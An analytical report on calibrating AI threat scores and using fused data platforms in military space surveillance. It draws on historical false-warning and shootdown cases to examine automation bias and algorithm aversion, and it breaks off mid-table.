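Agatha's "Interest Factor" measures how far a satellite's recent behavior departs from its baseline. Slingshot Aerospace's *AI Anomaly Detection Overview* recommended deeper analysis when the score exceeded 90 percent. The later version, *Anomaly Analytics Overview*, gives a figure of 0.01 for low orbit. A user who mistook the score for the probability of trouble would now be investigating satellites with a supposed 1 percent chance of it.

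Kwon and Yoon define PairWatch's score as an estimate of the probability that one satellite is making a hostile approach to another. But the software calculates the score from the size of a neural network's errors in reconstructing the pair's relative motion. A high score means that the motion differs from the patterns the network learned in training. The calculation doesn't ensure that 90 percent of pairs scoring 0.9 involve a hostile approach.

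OrbitGuard, the space-monitoring service that Grosvenor and colleagues describe, calculates confidence by rerunning each detection about 30 times, with small changes to the data that imitate measurement error. The operator sees a confidence score, an agreement rate and a flip rate, which indicate how stable the original result is. This helps operators find alerts that depend on one doubtful measurement. But software that mistakes formation flying for an attack could make the same mistake in every run and report high agreement.

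Even a score that was calibrated during development can be badly wrong in use if the base rate changes. The correction uses odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × strength of the evidence

Suppose developers train software on equal numbers of hostile and harmless maneuvers, and its scores are perfectly calibrated on that mixture. The odds of hostility before an alert are 1 to 1, so a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, means the evidence favors hostility by a factor of nine. If only one real maneuver in 10,000 is hostile, the odds before the alert are 1 to 9,999, and the same evidence raises them to 9 to 9,999. A maneuver that the software scores at 0.9 then has about a 0.09 percent chance of being hostile.

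Developers have too few real cases with known answers to recalibrate the score. The 11 Russian approaches in the PairWatch test involved only five inspector satellites, and Kwon and Yoon added 100 simulated approaches. Grosvenor and colleagues call historical proximity events "rare, incomplete, and weakly labeled" and also generate artificial ones. *Leveraging Orbital Dynamics with RF Signal Features* (2025) describes another detector that relies on simulated threats. Developers can simulate as many labeled examples as they want, but the labels reflect their own idea of how an enemy would behave.

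A few more real cases wouldn't solve the problem. If analysts learned that 18 of 20 alerts scored 0.9 had been hostile, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent.

It is also hard to agree on which cases count. Kwon and Yoon tried PairWatch on the Chinese satellite Shijian-21, which docked with a defunct BeiDou navigation satellite in 2022. The two satellites scored higher than most of the Russian approaches, which Kwon and Yoon present as evidence that the method works for other countries. But BeiDou is China's own system, and their definition of a hostile approach excludes targets owned by the approaching satellite's operator. PairWatch recognized an unusual close approach, but its high score was a false alarm as a warning of hostility.

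### The cost of acting on a false alarm

A flag that is probably false can still justify moving a satellite. Under the cost-loss rule, a $10,000 burn to protect a $100 million satellite is justified if the chance of a destructive attack is above 0.01 percent and the burn would prevent the loss. A 1 percent chance is 100 times that threshold. If the alarm proves false, the operator has lost some fuel and working time, and can usually bring the satellite back. Taking another look with a telescope costs even less.

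Accusing another government is different because an apology may not undo the damage of a false accusation, particularly if the other side has already responded. With a positive predictive value of 1 percent, an official who accused the satellite's owner after every flag would be wrong 99 times out of 100. An attack on the satellite would be even harder to undo, and it could start the conflict that the warning was supposed to help prevent.

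Dodging also has limits. A hostile satellite can follow its target, and a rival that knows an operator dodges every approach could make it waste fuel. But operators can plan for both problems. Moving a satellite requires far less evidence than blaming anyone, so a satellite controller and a commander need different "threat" thresholds.

### What operators told the MACHINA researchers

Little published research covers what military space operators say they want from automation. Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*, interviewed current and future users of MACHINA, a Space Force system that schedules telescopes around the world. A user enters an objective, such as tracking a particular satellite, and the software turns it into requests for individual telescopes. MACHINA does not score threats, so the interviews are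 only indirect evidence about how people treat threat scores.

According to the paper's text, there were eight interviewees. Three were testing the software as its developers added features. Four came from Detachment 1 of the 18th Space Defense Squadron, which watches known threats and looks for new ones. The eighth operated GEODSS, the military's network of deep-space telescopes. The paper's table of participants lists only seven, with three from the detachment. The researchers interviewed three people individually and held a group session with four from the detachment, which may explain the discrepancy. Participants' experience ranged from nine months to 40 years.

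They used cognitive task analysis, a method for working out how experienced people make decisions. In hour-long sessions, online or in person, three researchers asked about the hardest parts of the job, times when people had to improvise, and what they would need from an automated partner. Security rules prevented recording at the detachment, so the researchers took notes by hand there. At least two of them then separately reviewed each set of notes for needs the system should meet. They agreed on 22 needs and published seven as examples.

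One request was for help finding true maneuvers in noisy data. An interviewee complained that the existing system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap". Interviewees also wanted each satellite's maneuver history, to help them recognize departures from it. These requests concern whether the orbit changed and whether the change was unusual, the questions that better data can help settle.

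The operators also wanted to know which objectives were driving a schedule, how confident the system was, and what might go wrong. One wanted to preview a schedule before running it because so many observations failed for reasons users couldn't see. Explaining a schedule would let operators check it but, as with Manzey's students, wouldn't guarantee that they did.

Interviewees would not let MACHINA set priorities. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one said. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that people may have information about political events or changes in a commander's intentions that the software lacks. Another operator wanted to approve every schedule before it ran.

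The operators from the detachment also sketched their preferred display on a whiteboard. The display showed missed observations in red on a timeline but raised an alert only for those an operator had marked as critical, since most misses are routine and can wait. Limiting alerts this way is a practical defense against alarm fatigue.

The interviewees were mostly future users describing what they expected to need from unfinished software, and the three testers were helping to develop it. The researchers did not give anyone a bad schedule to see whether they would catch it. The interviews are good evidence of what a few specialists wanted, but they cannot show whether they would rely too much on the system in practice.

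### One obvious mistake

Practitioners also describe people rejecting useful software. In Breaking Defense's *To kill the kill chains*, Pat Biltgen, who worked on AI at the consulting firm Booz Allen, said that even when a system is right 99.9 percent of the time, people who see one obviously wrong answer conclude that the system is "never gonna work". He said people judge their own mistakes less harshly.

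Losing some trust in a tool after it makes a mistake is healthy, as it was for the students in the life-support experiment. It becomes algorithm aversion when people stop using a tool that would still improve their decisions.

When hostile maneuvers are rare, an accuracy of 99.9 percent is also weak evidence that a tool can detect them. If one maneuver in 10,000 is hostile, software that never flags anything is right 99.99 percent of the time. An analyst needs to know what share of hostile maneuvers the tool catches and what share of its flags are correct, and an accuracy figure alone doesn't show either.

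Lt. Col. Ashton Harvey, then chief technology officer at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, said that when AI finds something that makes no intuitive sense, people usually dismiss it as an error, although in many cases "it was just something we never imagined". This is dangerous when adversaries have good reason to try something new. But with a positive predictive value of 1 percent, an analyst who dismissed every strange finding would be right 99 percent of the time. Harvey gave no figures for how often such findings proved correct, so it is unclear whether people dismissed them out of aversion to AI or reasonable doubt. He and Biltgen were speaking at an AI event sponsored by Booz Allen, and both had professional reasons to want wider use of the technology.

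Thomas Roberts, a researcher at MIT, told Breaking Defense that decision-makers feel uneasy partly because AI models of satellite behavior are new and there is still much to learn about them. That unease seems justified while developers have so few real cases on which to test the models.

### What the analyst sees

In June 2024, SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon bought raw tracking data from companies but had not embraced services that interpret it. Companies now compete to supply that interpretation. Erwin (2026) writes in *The AI race to decode activity in orbit* that telling benign from threatening behavior is a central problem for military space operators, and that collision-avoidance systems were not designed to solve it.

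LeoLabs launched its Delta system in April 2026. It gives analysts a feed of events, a dashboard of each satellite's usual behavior and a dossier on each object. The software detects maneuvers, close neighbors, conjunctions and breakups, and ranks activity by how anomalous it is. LeoLabs advertises an average gap of less than 4.8 hours between observations of high-interest objects, so an analyst who doubts that an orbit changed could often check the same day. The dossier can help analysts judge intent but cannot establish it.

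Slingshot released its Portal platform in the same month, and within four months Portal had more than 630 users at 330 organizations, according to Payload. The anomaly page plots each satellite as a dot, colored on a scale from "Nominal" to "Outlier", and lists the "Top Five Spacecraft of Interest". Each entry gives the satellite's country and a reason such as "Orbital motion" or "Brightness variability". Clicking an entry opens charts of the satellite's altitude, brightness and close approaches, compared with those of similar satellites. The charts let an analyst check why Agatha picked out the satellite, which is an advantage over a score alone.

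The list could mislead analysts because a relative ranking has a top five even on a day when nothing important has happened. The country's name may also lead an analyst to read a routine burn as hostile. The ranking also prioritizes what analysts look at, a job that the MACHINA interviewees wanted to keep for people. An empty-looking chart doesn't rule out a recent anomaly. Slingshot Aerospace's *Understanding Portals Data Syncing* explains that Agatha runs once a day, at midnight UK time, so an anomaly can take about a day to appear.

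OrbitGuard is less finished. Grosvenor and colleagues report that the early stages of its screening system work, but they have only designed the final stage, which would combine the evidence into one ranked list of alerts. Screens from a simulated exercise show a protected satellite, approaching objects labeled with threat classifications, and possible escape routes. An operator must approve any maneuver. The company's guiding principle is that AI may propose an action but "validated physics" must determine whether it is safe. A physics check can establish whether an escape route avoids a collision, but it cannot verify the threat classification shown beside the route, which is the part most likely to influence a commander.

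LeoLabs promises operators "clarity and confidence," but neither its Delta product sheet nor its launch announcement (LeoLabs, 2026) reports a test with human users. Slingshot Aerospace's *User Experience Research* describes interviews and usability studies with operators but gives no results. Grosvenor and colleagues test their models extensively but report no trial in which analysts used OrbitGuard. A display can easily make analysts more confident without making them more accurate. To check for this, a developer would have to give analysts both correct and incorrect alerts and count how many of each they accepted.

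## How fused data platforms change the speed and checking of alerts

Alerts often come from a fused data platform, which is software that combines observations from many sensors with other information about the satellite into one picture or alert stream. The analyst does not have to open each source separately, but may no longer see what went into an alert, which can make it harder to check.

### From observation to alert

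The table follows an observation through such a platform, with one error that can occur at each stage.

| Stage | What the software does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Receives observations and converts their formats | A feed fails, and the gap looks like a quiet sky |
| Matching | Assigns each observation to an object in the catalog | Two nearby satellites swap identities |
| Merging | Combines the observations into one orbit | Contradictory measurements disappear into an average |
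| Scoring | Rates how unusual or dangerous the behavior is | An outdated label raises the score |
| Display | Shows the analyst an alert | The screen omits the sources and their ages |
| Onward messages | Sends the alert to other software | The receiving program counts it as new evidence |

When merging measurements, the software gives more weight to precise ones. If two independent sensors measure a satellite's position along its path with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the best combined estimate has a standard deviation of:

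σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Two independent measurements, each with a σ of 100 meters, combine to give a σ of 71 meters. But if the second is a copy of the first under another name, the software will still report 71 meters when the true figure is 100.

Counting four copies of one measurement as independent would halve the stated uncertainty. In the earlier example of a 500-meter pass, stating a σ of 100 meters when the true figure was 200 made the collision probability about 3,000 times too low. Duplicated data can therefore suppress a warranted collision warning.

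Now suppose the two sensors place the satellite 1,000 meters apart. With a σ of 100 meters each, they should almost never differ that much by chance. One may have observed the wrong object, or its clock may be off by an eighth of a second, which at orbital speed is enough to cause the gap. Software that averages the two positions will put the satellite midway between them, where neither sensor measured it, and still report an uncertainty of 71 meters. Good software tests for such conflicts before merging the data. An analyst who sees only the merged orbit cannot tell whether there was a conflict.

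### The Unified Data Library

The Space Force's Unified Data Library is a cloud repository that collects and distributes observations from the military, companies, universities and other countries. Separate command-and-control software uses observations to maintain the catalog and predict collisions.

In April 2023, GAO's *Space Situational Awareness* reported that the library was working but that the 18th and 19th Space Defense Squadrons did not use it in daily operations. Operators in the 19th received no notice when new data arrived and had to search the library by hand. They then had to send anything useful through two format converters and another interface, which took several minutes. The library's contractor said users could set up alerts and automatic connections, but the squadrons' old systems were not designed to connect to a network.

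The library could distribute data within milliseconds, but some officials told GAO that commercial data arrived too late to be useful. Companies sometimes took time to format and upload their observations, and military sensor sites also had delays. Officials also said they would need to calibrate outside data and monitor its quality before using it in Space Force missions.

GAO's *National Security Space* (2026) reports that the Space Force has since carried out the recommendation to plan how its systems would use the library. GAO's record of the recommendation describes a June 2024 plan for setting requirements, bringing organizations onto the library and writing user agreements. The plan does not establish how often squadron operators now use the library.

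The contract covering the library had a ceiling of $649 million and expired on July 31, 2026. Officials at the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, told GAO they were working on arrangements to continue the service.

During a test in early 2025, a new weather satellite's measurements of charged particles could not reach their main military user, an Air Force weather unit, through the library. The program has since fixed the problem, according to the *2025 Annual Report* of DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of new systems. If a data feed like this stopped without a warning on the display, an analyst could mistake missing data for calm conditions and so make an omission error.

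### The command software

The Advanced Tracking and Launch Analysis System (ATLAS) processes data from the military's radars and telescopes. The Space Force developed it to replace SPADOC, a system from the 1980s, after an earlier replacement program failed. The U.S. Space Force (2025) announced on September 30 that it had accepted ATLAS for operations. *Maj. Gen. Purdy highlights Space Force's acquisition transformation successes*, a later U.S. Space Force article, credits ATLAS with helping to process more than 170 launches and catalog more than 2,800 objects since then.

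DOT&E reported that in a test held before the Space Force accepted ATLAS, the system lacked the minimum functions needed to retire SPADOC. The Space Force had already narrowed the test because none of the software was fully developed.

In March 2026, a spokesperson said that SPADOC was no longer in operational use, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force anticipates first Kronos C2 contracts in April* (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues* quotes an official who said the service planned to retire it that year. These accounts may all be correct, since ATLAS could have improved after the test. But counts of launches and objects measure output, not whether operators notice when ATLAS is wrong. The operators' ratings of their own workload in the test don't measure that either.

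Kronos, a separate program since May 2025, covers mission planning, sensor tasking and the use of intelligence. The Space Force planned to award its first prototype contracts starting in April 2026. Lt. Col. Collin Greiser, a program manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wanted a catalog of tools ready for operators who ask for help with a problem. Such a catalog could get useful software to operators quickly, but it could also give them several tools that process the same observations and appear to confirm one another.

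Some of these systems already exchange messages with others. DOT&E describes a 2025 event in which the military's missile-defense command system communicated with the Space Force's command software, directed a missile-defense radar to observe objects in orbit, and received the radar's reports. Such links can bring in new observations quickly, but they also mean an alert may pass through several programs before a person sees it.

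### What fusion makes easier, and what it can hide

Military leaders want fusion partly because analysts already have more data than they can use. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Is Testing AI to Automate Ops—and Eyeing More*, Gen. B. Chance Saltzman, speaking as head of the Space Force, said analysts were overwhelmed and that he wanted software to tell them what mattered most. Lt. Gen. David Miller said that without fusion, a person facing too much data "picks their favorite rather than leveraging the suite".

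Miller's complaint is a good argument for fusion. An analyst who relies on a favorite feed may miss evidence in others, and copying data between systems by hand discourages cross-checks. A platform that shows radar and telescope tracks side by side could cut a check from several minutes to seconds, which should encourage analysts to verify more alerts.

The same platform can hide how old the data are. A display that updates every second can still show an orbit based on observations from before a burn. After nine hours, a burn of one meter a second would shift a satellite about 100 kilometers along its path from its expected position, compared with roughly 400 meters for Iridium 33's tiny burns.

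Licensing can make a source difficult to trace. Companies that put data in the library control who may open it, and broader access usually costs more. An analyst might receive a conclusion without being allowed to see the observations behind it. GAO describes a related problem with reports the Space Force buys about events on the ground. These usually arrive as PDF files, so users can view the images and analysis but cannot process the images further to check the result.

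### When a second report adds nothing

Repeated evidence can look like confirmation. In the earlier imaginary example, a maneuver flag was about 1 percent likely to be true because 99 hostile maneuvers and 9,999 harmless ones were flagged. The next table shows what happens when a second report also flags some of these maneuvers.

| Second report | Hostile maneuvers flagged twice | Harmless maneuvers flagged twice | Chance that a maneuver flagged twice is hostile |
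|---|---|---|---|
| Independent source with the same accuracy | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| Source that repeats a tenth of the first source's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| Report built on the same observations in the same way | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |

An independent source catches 99 percent of hostile maneuvers but repeats only 1 percent of the false alarms, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the maneuver is hostile by 99. Agreement from a third independent source would raise the chance to about 99 percent. A copy repeats every flag, true or false, so it leaves the odds unchanged, and even three copies under different company names would leave the chance at 1 percent.

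Two companies with separate telescopes might use the same model of air drag, or compare their observations with the same outdated orbit. If this makes the second company repeat just a tenth of the first one's false alarms, as in the middle row, its agreement is much weaker evidence of a real threat than it seems.

Disagreement between sources is also useful evidence. If an independent source with the same accuracy examined the maneuver and did not flag it, the chance of hostility would fall from 1 in 100 back to the original 1 in 10,000. A platform that shows only the first flag would then leave the analyst with an estimate 100 times too high. But a missing flag from a sensor that never observed the satellite is not evidence either way, so the analyst needs to know which sensors observed it.

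Separate sensors do not guarantee independent judgments about hostility. A radar and a telescope can each confirm that an inspection satellite moved toward another satellite. If the software behind both alerts classifies every close approach as an attack, both alerts will wrongly report an attack. The 50 percent figure applies only if the two sources make independent errors about whether the maneuver is hostile.

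Software can also count the same evidence twice. One program can publish an alert, a second can use it to raise a threat score, and the first can then treat that score as confirmation. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting. It can easily happen when platforms exchange conclusions without their sources, though neither GAO nor DOT&E measured how often it happens in space alerts.

The Space Force now has more sources for checking an alert. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet*, reports that the service chose Anduril, Intrack, Slingshot, LeoLabs, EOS and Northstar in October to provide extra tracking when needed. All six already work with the service, so their data may already be part of an alert. An analyst who asks LeoLabs to confirm a maneuver should first find out whether LeoLabs data produced the flag. If it did, a new observation could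 still be valuable, but reanalyzing the old ones would add little.

### The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the military, was seeking proposals for a platform that would fuse far more kinds of data. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* lists live video, satellite images, radar, sensor feeds, maps and classified intelligence reports. The software would have to assign events to threat actors, platforms or patterns and send its results to people and other machines.

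Alerts would carry confidence scores and would have to work whether an analyst reviews each one, a person supervises the system, or software acts automatically. DIU also requires "transparent reasoning" and "data provenance", a record of where the data came from. That record could let an analyst spot two alerts built on one observation, but it would protect an automated process only if the software also checked for duplicates.

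The system must make data available for display or search within five seconds of their arrival, and preferably within two. If observations came every 4.8 hours, roughly the gap LeoLabs advertises for high-interest objects, a new maneuver would go unobserved for an average of 2.4 hours. Cutting the processing time from five seconds to two would therefore barely shorten the total delay.

DIU sets numerical limits for delay and data volume but none for false alarms or misses. It favors bidders who can demonstrate better speed and accuracy than existing systems, or test their models on realistic cases, but does not require either. A company could therefore meet the five-second delay limit with alerts that are usually wrong. DIU would have to catch that in its own evaluation, for which it requires documentation of the models and their data.

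Missile defense explains much of the urgency. The call covers both space and missile threats, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes operators who must interpret unclear data about fast objects and allocate scarce interceptors. Seconds matter much more in that work than they do for most events in orbit.

### Minutes, hours and days

The following times are rough calculations from the physics of each event. They are upper limits on decision time, because detecting the threat and carrying out a response take up part of each.

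| Event | Time before arrival or closest approach | Five seconds as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A missile climbs from the ground to a satellite at 600 kilometers | About 6 minutes | 1.4% |
| A missile climbs to a satellite in geostationary orbit | About 5 hours | 0.03% |
| Screening finds a possible collision three days ahead | 3 days | 0.002% |
| A geostationary satellite drifts one degree a day toward another ten degrees away | 10 days | 0.0006% |

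Kelly Hammett, head of the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, told the conference covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine that people cannot be in the loop for some threats because of "the speed and scale" of the response required. His point about speed is strong for a missile that arrives in six minutes, but faster alerts help most when a useful response already exists. A satellite that immediately changed its speed by one meter a second would move only a few hundred meters before the missile arrived, and a homing missile could probably adjust.

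When one satellite takes ten days to approach another, people have time to investigate, so speed is a poor reason to remove them from the decision. The number of cases may be a better reason if hundreds of satellites are approaching others at once. But software could sort those cases and leave people to decide the few that might lead to an accusation or an attack.

Faster processing gives an analyst more time to think only if the deadline and workload stay the same. Suppose an analyst reviews 20 alerts in an eight-hour shift, which allows 24 minutes for each. Gathering the data takes 14 minutes and leaves ten for judgment. A fused platform cuts the gathering to one minute, leaving 23 for judgment. But if managers respond by assigning 120 alerts per shift, the analyst has only three minutes to judge each one, and so less time to find the software's mistakes than the ten minutes available before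 the platform was introduced.

Managers can also use the saved time to cut staff. T.J. Lincoln of the National Reconnaissance Office said at the same conference that automation had reduced one crew from about 17 people to three, who operated an entire constellation. This may be sensible when operations are routine, but it leaves fewer people to investigate when several things go wrong at once.

A deadline can shrink for the same reason. A commander who gets an answer in two minutes instead of two hours can use the extra time for another observation or a second opinion. That time is lost if the commander feels obliged to act as soon as the answer appears, and the decision is then made without the next observation, apart from any effect of time pressure on judgment.

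### Maven and the Minab school strike

The best available wartime example of a fused platform comes from ground targeting. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources and uses AI to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, a US Army corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. They describe this as a hundredfold cut in targeting time, but going from 2,000 people to 20 is also a hundredfold cut in staff, so the figure may describe labor rather than time.

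In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes, down from hours or days. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Teams can work in parallel and planners may have examined some targets before the war, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on each target. Still, giving each target an hour of one person's attention within that day would have required about 42 people working around the clock.

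One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

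The reported causes point to different failures. Outdated intelligence could lead to a wrong strike even if the software worked as designed, so Palantir's statement and that part of the press account could both be true. Ignored warnings would mean that someone had contrary evidence. Dismissing those warnings out of trust in the software would be automation bias, but people could also have dismissed them out of haste or confidence in their own judgment. Without official findings on how old the intelligence was, what reviewers saw and how long they had, the strike is weak evidence for automation bias.

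Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). Human approval does little to guard against outdated intelligence if the reviewer can only check it on another screen that uses the same record.

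Palantir is also among the contractors that DOT&E lists for the Space Force's command software. The two systems may work differently, and Maven's record cannot be used to estimate error rates in orbit. But old information could lead to a similar mistake on orbital platforms. Sensors may update a satellite's position several times a day while the catalog's entry for its owner or purpose stays the same for years. An analyst who sees a current position beside an old label could easily assume that both are current.

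## What military warning failures show about trusting and doubting machines

Inquiries and declassified records describe several older warning failures in far more detail than the Minab strike. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, machines reported nuclear missiles that did not exist, and the people on duty decided not to believe the warnings. In 1988 and 2003, US forces shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

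### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, used infrared satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and ground radars to track the missiles. Its computers analyzed the data and sent the results to command posts at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that the satellites and a radar that watched for submarine missiles also sent their data directly to those command posts. A SAC officer could therefore compare NORAD's conclusion with the data from those sensors.

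On November 9, 1979, a simulation of a mass attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, appeared on NORAD's live warning screens. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had somehow put it there, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Early press reports had blamed someone for loading the wrong tape.

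Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the incident for President Carter. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the alarm was false, but within a minute officials at SAC and the Pentagon saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. It took less than six minutes from the first alarm to conclude there was no attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, but Brown reported that no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

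The next major alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines so the aircraft could escape if the attack was real. SAC's screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

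Hart and Goldwater report that every command post decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the supposed attack followed no logical pattern, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer then called a conference with more senior officers, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference itself triggered precautions, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was wrong.

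The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the error. Three days later, NORAD reran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The system produced data "almost identical" to the first false warning, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), and some SAC crews started their engines again.

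From January 1979 through June 1980, the command posts held 147 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America, about one every four days. None of the threats was an attack, so the alerts' positive predictive value for attacks was zero. The staff still checked them, much as the students in the mining experiment kept checking alarms when checking had little downside. But Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that he was disturbed by a "complacency" about handling false alerts.

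### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Lt. Col. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

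Petrov was in a harder position than the officers at SAC because the error was in the sensor data, not in a message prepared from them. Soviet ground radars could provide independent evidence, but only after a missile came over the horizon, many minutes after launch, and Petrov had to decide before then. He told David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999 that he had concluded after about five minutes that the alarm was probably false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and as an engineer who knew the system, he did not fully trust it. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later detected nothing.

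Petrov's reasoning was sensible but not safe, because an enemy could begin with a few missiles aimed at leaders and command posts, and his rule would then have led him to dismiss a real attack. He also described his decision as partly a gut feeling, so it is hard to know how much of the reasoning came later. Most of what the public knows about those minutes comes from Petrov himself.

### What Aegis showed on the Vincennes

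On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served airliners and military aircraft. The Vincennes shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system combined long-range radar with computers, displays and missiles.

Kahn and colleagues wrote in their study of automation bias that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. They repeated this in the West Point paper and presented the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct identification. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports only part of that account.

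| | What the investigation established | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | The aircraft climbed from takeoff until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet | It was descending toward the ship |
| Identification signal | It sent a Mode III code, which civil and military aircraft both use | It had sent a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Aircraft type | Aegis could not determine this | It was an F-14 |
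| Route | It stayed inside a 20-mile-wide airway | It was suspiciously far from the center of the airway |

Adm. William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People still had to make that judgment. Aegis gave the crew correct altitude data and a signal consistent with an airliner, but no identification that they could have rejected.

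The Mode II code appeared once, on a separate device for querying aircraft. An operator had pointed the device at the Bandar Abbas area, and its aim did not automatically follow the airliner as the plane flew away. Atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far that day, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator attributed the code to the airliner and announced an F-14. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the air-defense coordinator accepted this identification despite the Mode III signal because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both. This part of the incident resembles a commission error more than algorithm aversion, although the device had probably detected a real signal that a person linked to the wrong aircraft.

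The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because they came mainly from a sailor whose own screen should have shown the aircraft climbing. The ship's senior air-defense officer put too much trust in his colleagues, not in the machine. He passed the reports to the captain without checking the screen in front of him, and later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

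A medical team suggested that the crew expected an attack and so rejected evidence that did not fit, a process called scenario fulfillment. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes two other possibilities. The crew may have read the falling distance to the aircraft as a falling altitude. Or Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen the Navy aircraft's descent and could have mistaken it for the airliner's. If so, the data were accurate but the system made them easy to misread.

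Capt. Will Rogers had about four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and less than one minute for the final decision. He still sought more evidence. The ship radioed warnings, which went unanswered, and listened for radar signals from the aircraft. Rogers held fire at 20 miles partly because the ship had detected none. A sailor also checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the time zones were confusing and the flight was late.

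None of these checks could prove that the aircraft was harmless, and the crew had good reason to fear an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one that holiday weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark the year before. The aircraft was labeled "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone called it an F-14, and Crowe argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way under that label. Gen. George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

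### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defense system shot down a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members. About a week later, it shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile. Ding counts the three incidents as a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

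Patriot was wrong in both shootdowns. It classified the Tornado as a missile designed to home in on radars. In the F/A-18 case, according to Ding, several Patriot radars close together were following the same aircraft, and their pulses produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. Training exercises had already shown that Patriot was also poor at distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

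The crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide and believed that a missile was heading for its radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery lacked its normal communication links, which left it with less information about the surrounding airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had also probably failed. So the crew had no second sensor or friendly signal to check the machine's classification against.

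Army guidance made trusting the Patriot system the default. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army instructed crews in 2002 to fight in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless a person stops it. Training emphasized drills over judgment, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged confidence in it. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode and a person approved the mistaken engagement.

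These were commission errors, but how far they reflected automation bias depends on what the crews could have known. Kahn and colleagues cite a researcher who found "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Ding argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override the system. Both can be right, because the Army taught crews to trust Patriot more than its record warranted, and the crews had little evidence to challenge it when they had to decide.

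### Why people doubted some machines and not others

| Case | Source of the error | Time to judge | Evidence against the alarm | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
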